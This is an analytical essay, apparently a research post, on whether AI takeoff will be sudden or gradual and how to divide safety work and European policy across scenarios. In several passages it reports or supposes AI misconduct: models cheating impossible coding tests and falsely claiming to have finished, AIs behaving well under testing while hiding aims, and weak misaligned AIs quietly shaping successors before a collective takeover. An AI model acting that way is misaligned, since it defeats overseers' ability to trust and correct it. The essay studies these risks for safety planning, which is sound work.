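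### Whether one project could outrun the others

Runaway progress at one company would not be a sudden jump in one system if its rivals were accelerating too, and several companies now appear to be accelerating. Chan and colleagues quote both OpenAI and Google as saying that their staff use AI in most parts of technical work. *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). The post also reports that OpenAI rated the self-improvement abilities of its Astra 6.2 model as High. These claims are loose, but they suggest that the feedback loop is not confined to one company.

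A system's capabilities can also jump without leaving it alone in the lead. Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was an extraordinary result, and many people would have expected an AI that could produce it to be far ahead of every other system. Mowshowitz reported in the same issue that more proofs were arriving quickly and that Google was producing some of them. We can't tell from a few weeks of mathematics how long a lead in AI research would last, but this lead brought nothing close to control over the rest of the world.

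Open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, also catch up fairly quickly. They trail the best closed models by about four months, according to a May 2026 estimate by Edwards and Emberson that Chan and colleagues cite. The leading company's closest rival with a closed model is presumably no further behind. However, the estimate covers released models, and a company could gain a longer lead by keeping its best system for internal research.

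A four-month lead also matters more when progress is faster. If the pace rose tenfold, it would be worth more than three years of progress at today's rate. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that small differences in technical skill could lead to large differences in capability and power. But the leader would keep its advantage for only four months if a rival was following the same path at the same speed. To outgrow the rest of the world, the leader would have to use that time to stop the rival or to gain resources faster than everyone else combined.

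Whether a lead in AI could become decisive depends on what it can be used for. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one in cyberspace, where AI can act without waiting for factories. Elsewhere, even a very capable AI needs time to run physical experiments and build supply chains. Ideas and technology also leak, and some advances help defenders more than attackers.

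A large AI company is much bigger than the small team in the original foom story, but it is still small compared with the world economy, and AI could suddenly expand its workforce. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top human researchers. Rivals with similar numbers of chips could do the same once they had a comparable system, so the outcome would still depend on how long the developer's lead lasted.

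Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of people and organisations would have enough computing power to train the new kind of AI in his scenario once its design was known. But a single training run might take the first project all the way to superintelligence, perhaps within a week of the AI showing any sign of importance, and nobody could copy it in time. If the same process took two years, his upper estimate, many groups could get there at nearly the same moment. The chance of a single winner after a large step therefore depends on how well the design is kept secret and how much of the step happens at once.

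### From forecasts to a probability

Researchers who forecast rapid AI progress usually predict the arrival of some ability without saying how many projects will have it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate prediction) estimated the chance that the growth of effective computing would accelerate threefold by 2029. Effective computing combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms. They also cite Clark's May 2026 prediction about an AI able to build its own successor without human help.

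Lifland and colleagues forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point when a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Mowshowitz reviewed that forecast in *Quickly, There's No Time* in November 2026 and thought it somewhat too confident.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
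| Christiano | Late 2021 | A fast takeoff | About one in three |
| Experts in METR's study | August 2025 | Growth of effective computing triples by 2029 | 20% (median) |
| Superforecasters in METR's study | August 2025 | The same | 8% (median) |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028 | 60% |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | "Likely" |
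| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |

Each of these events could happen at several companies within months of each other, so none of these figures is the probability of a sudden jump in one system. Christiano's figure also no longer reflects his expectations. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano argued in November 2026 that AI was on course for very rapid progress, with a potential takeover by AIs within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. This is relevant to people who cite his older work as a reason to expect a comfortable transition. Byrnes's central expectation is that superintelligence will arrive suddenly in a world much like today's, but he doesn't give a probability.

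Some invented numbers show how the parts combine. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a large step, and a 60% chance that such a step leaves one winner. If there is no large step, suppose there is a 30% chance that runaway feedback happens fast enough to count as sudden, and a 15% chance that this leaves one winner. The first route contributes 3 percentage points and the second about 4.3, so the total chance of a sudden jump that leaves one winner is a little over 7%.

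With these numbers, the answer depends mostly on how likely runaway feedback is to leave one winner. If that chance falls from 15% to 5%, the total probability falls to about 4.4%. If it rises to 40%, the total is about 14%. Those totals are close to the points at which the worked example switches from spending nothing on the sudden case to spending everything on it. Two people who agree about how fast AI will improve could therefore disagree about whether to prepare for a sudden jump if only one of them expects rivals to keep up.

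If someone persuaded by Byrnes raised the chance of a large step from 5% to 50%, the total would rise to about 32%, almost all of it from a kind of AI that does not exist yet.

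## Whether work done before the jump would help

The worked example assumes that a unit of early work is worth as much as a unit of later work. This probably overstates the value of early work on a sudden jump, because researchers would have no slightly weaker versions of the system to study beforehand. Early work is therefore most needed in the scenario where researchers know least about the system they have to make safe.

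Cotton-Barratt and Ord saw this nearsightedness as a reason to hope for a gradual takeoff, in which safety work might become several times more valuable. But the nearsightedness also weakens their advice to aim today's research at fast takeoffs, because anyone who follows that advice has to work without seeing the threat.

### Discounting early work

Let d be the value of an early unit of work in the sudden case, as a fraction of the value of a later unit. If the field spends x units on the sudden case, the total there is now F + dx instead of F + x, and the field maximises:

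p ln(F + dx) + (1 − p) ln(S + B − x)

Moving the first unit to the sudden case gains pd / F and loses (1 − p) / (S + B). The move is worthwhile if:

p > F / (F + d(S + B))

With the original numbers (B = 10, F = 5, S = 100) and no discount, this gives 5/115, or about 4.3%, as before. With d = 0.25, it gives 5/32.5, or about 15.4%. When the best allocation lies between 0 and B, it is x = p(S + B) − (1 − p)F/d.

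| Value of an early unit in the sudden case (d) | Sudden case gets some work above | Sudden case gets all ten units above | Units for the sudden case at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3% | 13.0% | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 16.7% | 2 |
| 0.25 | 15.4% | 23.1% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 31.3% | 37.5% | 0 |

A discount of 0.25 is not extreme, since "several times more valuable" implies it if "several" means four. At a probability of 10%, no work goes to the sudden case once the discount, d, falls below about 0.41.

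The table counts early work on the gradual case at full value, which is also too generous. If that work loses three quarters of its value too, the threshold drops back to about 4.7%, and at a 10% probability the sudden case should get all ten units. The risk that early work misses its target therefore weakens the case for concentrating on a sudden jump only if the work misses more often there than in the gradual case. That is likely if a gradual takeoff starts from systems like today's, because researchers could then correct their early mistakes as they went along.

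The value of early work also depends on whether researchers all prepare for the same kind of AI. Suppose a jump could come from any of four kinds, all equally likely, and work on one kind is useless for the others. If the field spreads its effort evenly, a quarter of the work is certain to be useful in a jump. If everyone works on the same kind, there is a one in four chance that all of the work is useful, and otherwise none of it is. If the probability of a jump is 20%, a field that spreads its effort should give the sudden case six units, while a field that works on only one kind should give it about 1.8. A single researcher can hardly work on four kinds of AI at once, but different researchers can choose different ones.

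### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson thinks most early work would not help. In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he imagined asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. They could have founded a field to study nuclear war, but they would have known nothing useful about it. He thinks people should build a field only shortly before they need it.

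He acknowledged that engineers often study accidents that never happen. The designers of a nuclear plant, for example, work through everything that could break and what would follow. But they can do this because they have a specific design to examine, and he thought people almost never do it usefully with an abstract description of a system.

Hanson expects ordinary institutions to cope in the meantime. He wrote in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that a taxi firm would soon notice and replace a scheduling AI that stopped sending cars to the right places. An AI that ran a company or an army might stop obeying its owners, but people have long experience of managers and generals who do the same. Competition limits how badly any one employer or landlord can treat people, and liability insurance can compensate bystanders. Hanson also argued that money invested now will pay for much more analysis later,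 when people can see how AI systems work.

He makes an exception for a sudden local jump, which he considers unlikely. If human-level AI is two centuries away on average but could appear all at once in any year, the chance that it appears next year is about half a percent. He thinks that is high enough to justify acting now.

Even without a jump, he wanted a few people to keep watch so that someone would notice when it was time for serious work. He suggested a dozen might be enough, or perhaps a hundred if their work was interesting for other reasons. He feared that a much larger and louder movement would raise the alarm too early, and that the public would then ignore it when the danger was real.

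Hanson kept his general view after language models became widely used. Liron Shapira, who debated him in 2024, reported that Hanson put the probability of an AI catastrophe below 1%, while Shapira's own estimate was around 50%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share Hanson's premise that AI will resemble earlier technologies. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming anything like a separate species.

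The economist Roger Myerson (2026) is less sure that institutions will keep working. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, he warns that AI could concentrate global power in a way that undermines vital political institutions, and that people may discover AI's dangers too late to avert them. If he is right, the institutions Hanson relies on could weaken just when people need them, even if AI improves smoothly.

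### Urgency without a jump

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, thought there were good reasons to hurry even without a sudden jump. In 2019 he published a list of these reasons, which he had drafted in August 2017 in reply to Hanson.

His first reason was that property rights may not survive a large gap in ability between people and AIs, which could open up even if thousands of competing AIs advanced together. AIs might also take over more of the economy at a pace that is slow for them but fast for people. People would then have little time to solve the alignment problem before they owned only a small share of everything, even if nobody broke the law.

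He also worried about competition between safe and unsafe systems. The extra requirement that an AI share human values may make it more expensive to design and run. If the first human-level AIs don't share those values, AIs that do may never catch up. One reader replied that developers have to make their AI controllable anyway, because nobody wants a product they can't control. But the reader thought full alignment with human values was a different and probably much harder problem, so commercial pressure may lead developers to solve only the easier one.

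Wei Dai's last reason was manipulation. Superintelligent AI may arrive soon after human-level AI, and it could probably produce propaganda or philosophical arguments that change what people believe and value. Even someone whose property was safe might need an equally capable AI with the right values to protect them from manipulation.

If these reasons are sound, much of the later help could come too late to matter even in a gradual takeoff. In the worked example with d at 0.25, if only 20 of the 100 later units arrive in time, the probability of a sudden jump must reach 40%, up from 15.4%, before that case gets any early work. Wei Dai's list therefore supports early work on AI safety, but it weakens the reason for concentrating that work on a sudden jump.

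Hanson's main reply was that AI was nowhere near close enough. Wei Dai quoted Christiano's guess that human labour had a 15% chance of becoming obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty. Hanson called these numbers "crazy extreme" and said he would happily bet against them. Wei Dai admitted he knew of no really good argument that human-level AI would arrive within a few decades. But he thought the safest approaches to alignment might require solving philosophical problems that could take a century, so a clear warning ten years ahead would come much too late.

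### Money, time and talent

Hanson replied that solving problems depends mostly on how many resources people devote to them, not how long they take. If so, a large late effort can replace a small early one. This could work even in a fast takeoff, which may still come with enough warning for people to move resources in time.

Several readers doubted this. One pointed out that some scientific fields have received a thousand times more resources without progressing anything like a thousand times faster. This reader thought progress depends on hours of good research that build on one another. Another compared alignment to inventing general relativity, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and that fifty physicists as good as him would not have finished fifty times sooner.

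A reader who knew software development guessed that output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that formula, ten people working for ten years achieve as much as ten billion people working for one year. The formula is not reliable at that extreme, but even a much weaker version would mean that a last-minute rush could not replace years of steady work.

But a field can try many ideas at once. If the solution is a single breakthrough that a small team could make, as public-key encryption was, each extra team adds an independent chance of success. If each team has a 1% chance per year, a hundred teams have about a 63% chance of success in one year, the same as one team has in a hundred years. Adding independent teams would not work for a project like the moon landing, where thousands of people had to build parts that fitted together.

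Alignment research probably includes some problems that extra researchers could help solve in a takeoff lasting a few weeks, such as finding a missing idea, and others that they could not, because each step takes months and depends on the last. Early researchers should therefore prefer slow problems whose solutions don't depend much on the design of the AI. Wei Dai's philosophical problems might qualify. Hanson doubted that solving them would help much, and expected more from work on concrete systems once people could see those systems.

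Hanson and Wei Dai also disagreed about what people can save for later. Money can earn a return, but Wei Dai pointed out that a researcher who stays away from alignment this year does not create an extra researcher in the future. The researcher can spend the time learning instead. A funder who waits may not gain much either, because by the time the danger is obvious, there will probably be plenty of money, and it may still be hard to turn it into qualified researchers. Hanson answered that there must be something people can reallocate, or there would be nothing to debate. Wei Dai agreed that people and money could go to another cause today, but that is different from saving them for alignment later.

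### Systems to study now

Much of this debate took place before anyone had a general-purpose AI to examine. Researchers can now study real failures in widely used systems. According to developers' figures cited in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples.

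The case for waiting is now weaker by Hanson's own standard. In the AI Impacts interview, he expected human-level AI to take at least a century. When the interviewers described researchers who were preparing for systems much like existing ones within 20 years, he didn't object to their strategy if that assumption was right, but he thought it unlikely. The assumption looks much more reasonable now than it did in 2019, because AI does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it.

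How much this helps with a sudden jump depends on where the jump comes from. If today's systems start to improve themselves very quickly, the AI that pulls ahead will descend from models that researchers can already test, so d might be fairly high. If the jump comes from the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects, tests on language models may reveal little about it, so d might be close to zero.

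Splitting the sudden case in this way also splits its probability. The invented figures used earlier gave a 3% chance that a new kind of AI leaves one winner and a 4.3% chance that runaway feedback does. With the original numbers and no discount, a unit of work that helps only with runaway feedback does about as much good as a unit of work on the gradual case. A unit that helps only with the new kind of AI does about 30% less. With even a small discount, both would do less good than work on the gradual case, although work on today's models may also be useful in a gradual takeoff.

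### AI as the later workforce

AI may now do much of the later safety work that Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected from a worried public. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well AI can do one part of that work.

Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known faults in smaller language models, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling the truth). Five AI agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each could see what the others had tried. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result. A good score required improvement on three to five public tests at once, and the program disqualified any method that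 significantly reduced general ability. The agents were not allowed to use a stronger model's answers as training data.

For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test that the AI researchers had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven faults for which they submitted ideas, and the AI took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. The comparison favored the AI because the people could not test and improve their ideas. The AI's winning score was also the best of roughly 150, so luck probably inflated it. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have done better than these participants.

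An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while a human researcher cost $150 an hour. Five AI researchers working for 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, which would pay for a little over six hours of a human researcher's time. This still supports Hanson's claim that money can buy far more analysis later, at least for problems of this kind.

The team also ran a test closer to what an AI company might do. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After training on that data, the early version scored 65% on a simulated audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

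In these experiments, people already knew what the faults were and how to measure them. An AI researcher can't improve a score for a danger that nobody has thought to test. Some dangers may also appear only when an AI works for days on one task. Each experiment on them would take much longer, so safety might progress more slowly than capability. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most of which involved only resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

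Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, explain why the harder parts of alignment may be difficult to automate even if the AI has no hidden aims. Someone has to judge whether all the evidence shows that a new system is safe, but there is no clear standard for getting that judgement right, and people may get it wrong in consistent ways. An AI that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. Copies of the same AI are also likely to share blind spots. If ten checks each miss a fault one time in ten, all ten would miss it only once in ten billion cases if they were independent, but could miss it as often as one time in ten if they shared a blind spot.

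Other sciences have recovered from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues fear that alignment researchers won't get the same chance, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. That risk is also a problem for Hanson's plan to deal with most failures as they appear.

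Automated research could either strengthen or weaken the case for preparing for a sudden jump. Suppose it raises the amount of later safety work from 100 units to 2,000 in a gradual takeoff but leaves it at 5 units in a sudden one. Even if early work on the sudden case is worth only a quarter as much as later work, it is then worthwhile if the probability of a sudden jump is above about 1%. If automation also raises later work in the sudden case to 100 units, the threshold rises to about 17%.

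The second possibility has some support, since the AI researchers in the experiment needed only hours to find useful methods, and even a short takeoff may last weeks. However, in the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI helps make the next one safe, which depends on the gap between generations staying small. Runaway feedback might pass through many such generations, with at least a few days to work on each. But if a new kind of AI went straight from unimpressive to superintelligent, today's models would have to assess a system far more capable than they are.

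## Work that pays off in several scenarios

A researcher who can't tell which kind of takeoff is coming can look for work that is useful in several scenarios. One way to find it is to ask what would stop people from noticing and fixing a dangerous fault in an AI. A sudden jump would stop them, but so would other things that could happen in a gradual takeoff.

Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) argued that if this works for AI alignment, people will probably survive, since they can fix the problems they see. He concluded that AI kills everyone mostly in worlds where trial and error fails, so people who want to lower the risk of extinction should mostly work on those worlds.

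Wentworth's argument resembles the argument from later help, because both give less weight to futures in which other people will probably solve the problem. But Wentworth divides futures by whether people can learn from their mistakes, which depends only partly on the length of the takeoff.

### Why trial and error might fail

A sudden jump breaks the process because the first system to make it has to be safe on the first attempt. Deception also breaks the process, because an AI with its own aims may behave well during testing.

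People can also hide problems from themselves. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers whenever fewer error messages appear on his dashboard. The developers soon learn to make the program fail silently, so customers have as much trouble as before but the executive no longer hears about it. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI, has the same flaw. People rate an AI's behaviour, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. This fixes some faults that the raters notice, but it also favours behaviour whose faults they overlook. The AI doesn't have to be very capable for this to happen.

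Sometimes people miss a danger because they don't know what to look for. Suppose someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it, finds that it works and shares the plans. If nobody thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, they would not have found out by testing the generator. In a real case, leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm took decades of widespread use to appear, so a laboratory test could not have shown it.

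Asking an AI what to look for may not help either. Wentworth describes a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder by a process that looks like a strange ritual. One AI tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ritual lets people see distant places. He doesn't know enough to judge between them, and testing the first claim would require mixing explosives on the instructions of an AI he has no reason to trust.

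Wentworth takes his last cause from Christiano. Trial and error can show what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether her victory would help create the society Bob wants. People who pursue what they can measure may drift away from what they care about, as when a police force reduces complaints by suppressing them.

Only the first of these causes requires a jump. Wentworth thought fast takeoff and deception were among the most immediately dangerous ways for trial and error to fail, but he did not count them among the most robust. His argument is therefore a better reason to work on exposing hidden faults than to prepare for suddenness alone. A method that exposes such faults would help in a gradual takeoff, and also in a sudden one if it worked on the system that jumps.

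### How much risk remains where feedback works

Wentworth's argument depends on how safe people are in futures where trial and error works. Suppose it works in 80% of futures, and AI still causes a catastrophe in 10% of those. In the other 20%, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. The first group contributes 8 percentage points of risk and the second contributes 16. Removing a tenth of the risk in the first group does as much good as removing a twentieth in the second, so Wentworth's advice holds only if removing a given fraction of the risk is at most twice as hard in the second group as in the first.

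That may not be true. One reader pointed out that technical fields usually progress by trial and error, so other approaches probably achieve less. Early work on a sudden jump also has to proceed without trial and error.

The reader also objected that feedback comes in degrees. Tests can be useful even if they are slow or give unclear results, and people can sometimes recast a difficult problem so that they can test ideas about it. For example, researchers would like an AI to report what it knows, even when people would find another answer more convincing. They can study this without a superintelligence by having one researcher propose a method and another look for a case in which it would fail. The reply was that making hidden things visible enough to test is one of the main ways to attack the problem.

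Christiano agrees that people may have to get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters, but he thinks they can still learn from experiments beforehand. Researchers can already build small models of alignment failures and measure how far their tools fall short. But these experiments don't force a company to solve the problem before it builds a more powerful AI. Christiano therefore thinks the lack of such pressure makes the institutional problem far harder but affects the scientific problem much less. If he is right, some of the avoidable risk comes from scenarios where researchers understand the danger and companies go ahead anyway.

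### An attempt to iterate carefully

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a post from October 2025, applies Wentworth's list to an imaginary AI named Yunna. Yunna has roughly human-level ability, can run as thousands of cooperating copies, and thinks in text that people can read. Its developers have trained it to be corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction and shutdown, but their training examples contain mistakes. Specialists study its internal workings and set traps to catch bad behaviour. The writer asks whether such a team could make Yunna fully corrigible step by step. He or she thinks the attempt would be reckless and would probably fail, but doubts that anyone can know in advance that it must fail.

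The post sorts Wentworth's causes into three groups and gives rough guesses of how likely each is to lead to disaster: 25% for a jump in capability, 50% for deception and hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about what people want and how to measure it. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%.

The writer offered these numbers only as thinking out loud, but they suggest which problems matter most. Eliminating only the risk from jumps would raise the chance of success from 11% to 15%. Eliminating only deception and hidden problems would raise it to about 23%, and eliminating only the confusion would raise it to about 38%. The confusion may also be the hardest to eliminate, so it isn't necessarily where the next researcher should work. The 25% for jumps is too low for a foom scenario, because the writer was imagining a jump from an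 IQ of about 150 to 170 and accepted that a large enough jump would defeat every precaution.

A critic replied that the post moved too quickly from an AI that behaves corrigibly to one that thinks that way. Training can reward Yunna for saying that it has searched its own mind for dangerous plans, but cannot directly reward it for searching, and pretending may be easier. The writer compared this to teaching algebra, where a student might cheat on one test. If the student also passes harder tests with the teacher out of the room and can write essays on the underlying principles, it becomes reasonable to believe that the student knows algebra.

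The critic thought that people who rely on indirect evidence like this usually end up measuring something else. The algebra comparison is also weaker for an AI that knows people are testing it, because a test of ability is much harder to fake than a test of motives. If so, years of extra testing in a gradual takeoff would help much less than they seem to.

### Problems that can't wait

Matthew Barnett gave advice close to Wentworth's. He thought people could deal with many problems as they came up in a gradual takeoff, so he advised those who expect one to work now on questions that nobody can solve that way.

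One of his readers doubted that the first group of problems was very large. The reader asked for an example of an alignment failure that would be easy to solve once researchers could reproduce it, and could not find one among the problems they were studying. For example, if programmers patch a badly chosen goal each time an AI exploits it, the AI may find the next loophole.

Other readers worried about AIs that have bad aims but are too weak to seize power alone. Such an AI would have no reason to rebel yet. It could follow instructions, earn money for its owner and quietly influence the design of later systems. Every company would profit from using more of these AIs, and each one would add only slightly to the danger. Eventually the AIs might be strong enough to take over together.

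Barnett answered that some attempts would fail before one succeeded, and people would learn from the failures and correct later systems, though he did not recommend relying on this. His answer is reasonable for AIs that act too early. It is less convincing if the AIs can judge their chances well, or if people see the failures but make too much money to stop. A reliable way to detect bad aims would be valuable under both Barnett's advice and Wentworth's, since more time alone would not produce one.

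### Five kinds of work

The table gives rough judgements of what five kinds of work, if people do them now, would be worth in each kind of takeoff.

| Kind of work | Sudden single-system jump | Gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of agents | High if it succeeds | Moderate |
| Interpretability | High if the AI descends from today's models, otherwise low | High |
| Security of model weights | High before the jump, low afterwards | High |
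| Evaluation | Low to moderate | High |
| Emergency planning | Low | Moderate to high |

The theory of agents uses mathematics and philosophy to study how any system that pursues goals would behave. Because it doesn't depend on one design, it might apply even to a brain-like AI that nobody has built. In a gradual takeoff, later researchers could do much of this work and check their ideas against real systems. A recent example is CAST, a proposal for building corrigible AI. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* defends CAST but admits that nobody can yet define corrigibility mathematically. Starting early would help, but the theory might still be unfinished when someone needs it.

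Interpretability researchers study what happens inside an AI to learn how it reaches its answers. If they succeed, they could uncover deception that no behavioural test would reveal. One participant in the October 2025 discussion noted that researchers can already observe some of a model's internal workings and run crude checks for deception. These tools might also work on a system descended from today's models, but perhaps not on a new kind of AI. They could fail even on a descendant of today's models. In one scenario in *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, a company's lie detectors use older models as a standard of normal behaviour. The detectors can't be trusted because the older models may already have learned to deceive.

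Model weights are the numbers an AI learns during training, and anyone who copies them can run the AI without its owner's safeguards. Good security reduces that danger whether AI takes off gradually or suddenly, but it would help less after a sudden jump, because defences against human thieves may not contain a superintelligence. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* suggests that countries such as France and Germany consider building data centres that meet the third or fourth level of a security scale from the research organisation RAND. These data centres take years to build, so work would have to start well before a sudden jump for them to be ready in time.

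Evaluation means testing what an AI can do and how it behaves. For example, developers recently tested how often Claude Opus 4.7 cheats on impossible coding tasks. Developers can use a result like that to change the next model and test again, so evaluation is most useful when there are many rounds of testing before the danger becomes severe. In a sudden jump, the last model anyone has time to test may be much weaker than the one that poses the danger. Tests of how well AI does AI research might still give some useful warning if someone has already decided how to respond to a bad result.

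Emergency planning prepares governments and companies to act quickly in a crisis. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, argue that Europe needs a preparedness plan. A plan could help in a crisis like the one in a Centre for Future Generations scenario, where terrorists use AI to make a virus and release it at an airport. Intelligence agencies notice suspicious signals, airlines cancel flights in time, and a lockdown contains the outbreak. But the agencies in that scenario have superintelligent AI of their own. After a sudden jump in a single system, they would have nothing to match the system they were trying to stop. A plan could still help just before the jump, for example by settling who can order a company to halt a training run.

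### A small chance everywhere

A plan that works in only one scenario can be a better choice than one that works in several. In one forum commenter's example, a gradual takeoff has an 80% probability and a sudden one has 20%. Plan A has a 50% chance of working in a gradual takeoff and no chance in a sudden one. Plan B has a 5% chance in either. Overall, Plan A has a 40% chance of success and Plan B has 5%, so someone who can carry out only one of them should choose Plan A.

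But a single research team usually chooses only which plan to join. Suppose many people are already working on Plan A, so one more team would raise its chance of success in a gradual takeoff from 50% to only 50.5%. Few people are working on Plan B, so one more team would raise its chance from 5% to 6% in both kinds of takeoff. Considering each plan separately, joining Plan A adds 0.4 percentage points to the overall chance of success, and joining Plan B adds 1 point.

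This estimate still overstates Plan B's value, because in a gradual takeoff Plan B matters only if Plan A fails. If the two plans succeed or fail independently, the team adds 0.38 points by joining Plan A and 0.6 by joining Plan B. Plan B remains the better choice, but by a smaller margin. A different team that would raise Plan A's chance of success by a full point would add 0.76 points by joining Plan A, making Plan A the better choice for that team.

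Suppose, with the same numbers, that a third plan could work only in a sudden jump. A team working on it would add as much as the team that joins Plan B only if it raised the chance of success in a sudden jump by about 3 points, compared with 1 point for Plan B. A researcher choosing between general and specialised work therefore has to estimate how much less effective the general work would be in a sudden jump. If the specialised work would be ten times as effective there, it is the better choice with these numbers, even though it will probably never be needed.

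### Twenty policies for five futures

Governments also have to prepare without knowing which future is coming. The Centre for Future Generations chose twenty policies for Europe that it expects to be useful in all five of its scenarios for advanced AI. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) had developed the scenarios in *Advanced AI* by consulting experts and combining possible answers to several uncertain questions into consistent stories for policymakers. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK government's science office (GO-Science), similarly combines six uncertainties into five scenarios.

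In the Centre's Plateau scenario, AI progress slows and the technology spreads widely. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete, while in Diplomacy, a serious incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk leads governments to cooperate. In Take-off, AI automates its own research.

The Centre started with more than forty possible policies, many of them from the work of Negele and colleagues. Seven staff members independently scored each policy from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty. They also judged how it would perform in each scenario, said how confident they were in recommending it, and picked their ten favourites. The Centre kept twenty policies that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and votes. It marked a policy as potentially controversial, but did not automatically reject it, if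 three or more evaluators saw serious drawbacks in particular scenarios or thought the policy's value depended heavily on which future came about.

The Centre gave six of the twenty policies its highest rating for urgency, including hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and funding basic safety science. It also rated safety science as politically feasible and relatively easy to carry out. The Centre's reason for recommending safety science changes with the scenario. In Take-off, alignment research has to come before jumps in capability, while in Plateau it could help protect models that anyone can download and alter.

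Other policies help more in some scenarios than in others. The Centre thinks partnerships with countries such as Canada and Japan would be essential in Arms Race but only moderately valuable in Take-off, where events would move faster than diplomacy. Its plan to make European industry indispensable to AI companies is less relevant in Take-off, because rapid automation might bypass traditional industrial partners. The evaluators expect every policy on the list to have some benefit in every scenario, though the benefit may be small in some of them.

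The study relies on the judgement of seven colleagues at the organisation that wrote the scenarios, and the Centre describes the scores as indicative rather than precise. The study gives the scenarios no probabilities and doesn't estimate how much good another euro or researcher would do, so readers can't use it to make the marginal comparison between Plans A and B, for example. The selection also favours widely useful policies by design, so it would probably leave out a measure that was extremely valuable in one scenario and useless in the others.

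Scoring policies one at a time also doesn't capture how they depend on one another, as the Centre admits. A joint European research institution, for instance, might need new data centres before it could train large models. The Centre warns governments not to pick and choose, because a missing part could undermine the rest. If the policies are that interdependent, a government that can afford only five can't simply choose the five with the best scores.

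Take-off is also much slower and less concentrated than a sudden single-system jump. In the Centre's scenario, companies begin to focus on automating their research in 2025, and by 2027 the leaders have tripled its pace. Two days after an American company releases a powerful model late that year, a Chinese rival publishes competing models. Most people have several years to respond, and the leading companies never leave all their competitors behind. A policy that the evaluators rated critical in Take-off could therefore be of little use in a jump that lasted a few weeks.

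## Choices that change the odds of a sudden jump

A government that could do little during a sudden jump may still be able to make one less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised assuming a fast takeoff only in technical safety work. They thought people choosing a strategy, such as which kind of AI to encourage, should not make that assumption, because their choice affects whether a fast takeoff happens. They wanted anyone with influence to push towards a slow takeoff, and were not sure the safety community had given this enough weight.

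### A gain inside the scenario and a cut in its probability

Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose a sudden jump has a probability (p) of 10%. The chance of a good outcome is 20% in a sudden jump (s) and 70% in a gradual takeoff (g). The overall chance of a good outcome is then 65%:

ps + (1 − p)g = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.65

A technical project that raises s from 20% to 22% adds 0.2 percentage points to this total. A policy that lowers p from 10% to 9% adds 0.5 points, because it moves one point of probability from a scenario where people succeed 20% of the time to one where they succeed 70%. The technical project would have to raise s by five points to match the policy.

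Someone who plans as if the jump were certain in effect sets p to 1, so they will overlook the policy and may also support harmful projects. Suppose a laboratory wants to build a self-improving AI under close supervision so that researchers can study it. The study raises s from 20% to 25%, but the know-how spreads and raises p from 10% to 12%. The overall chance of a good outcome falls to 64.6%, but the project still looks excellent to anyone who considers only the sudden jump.

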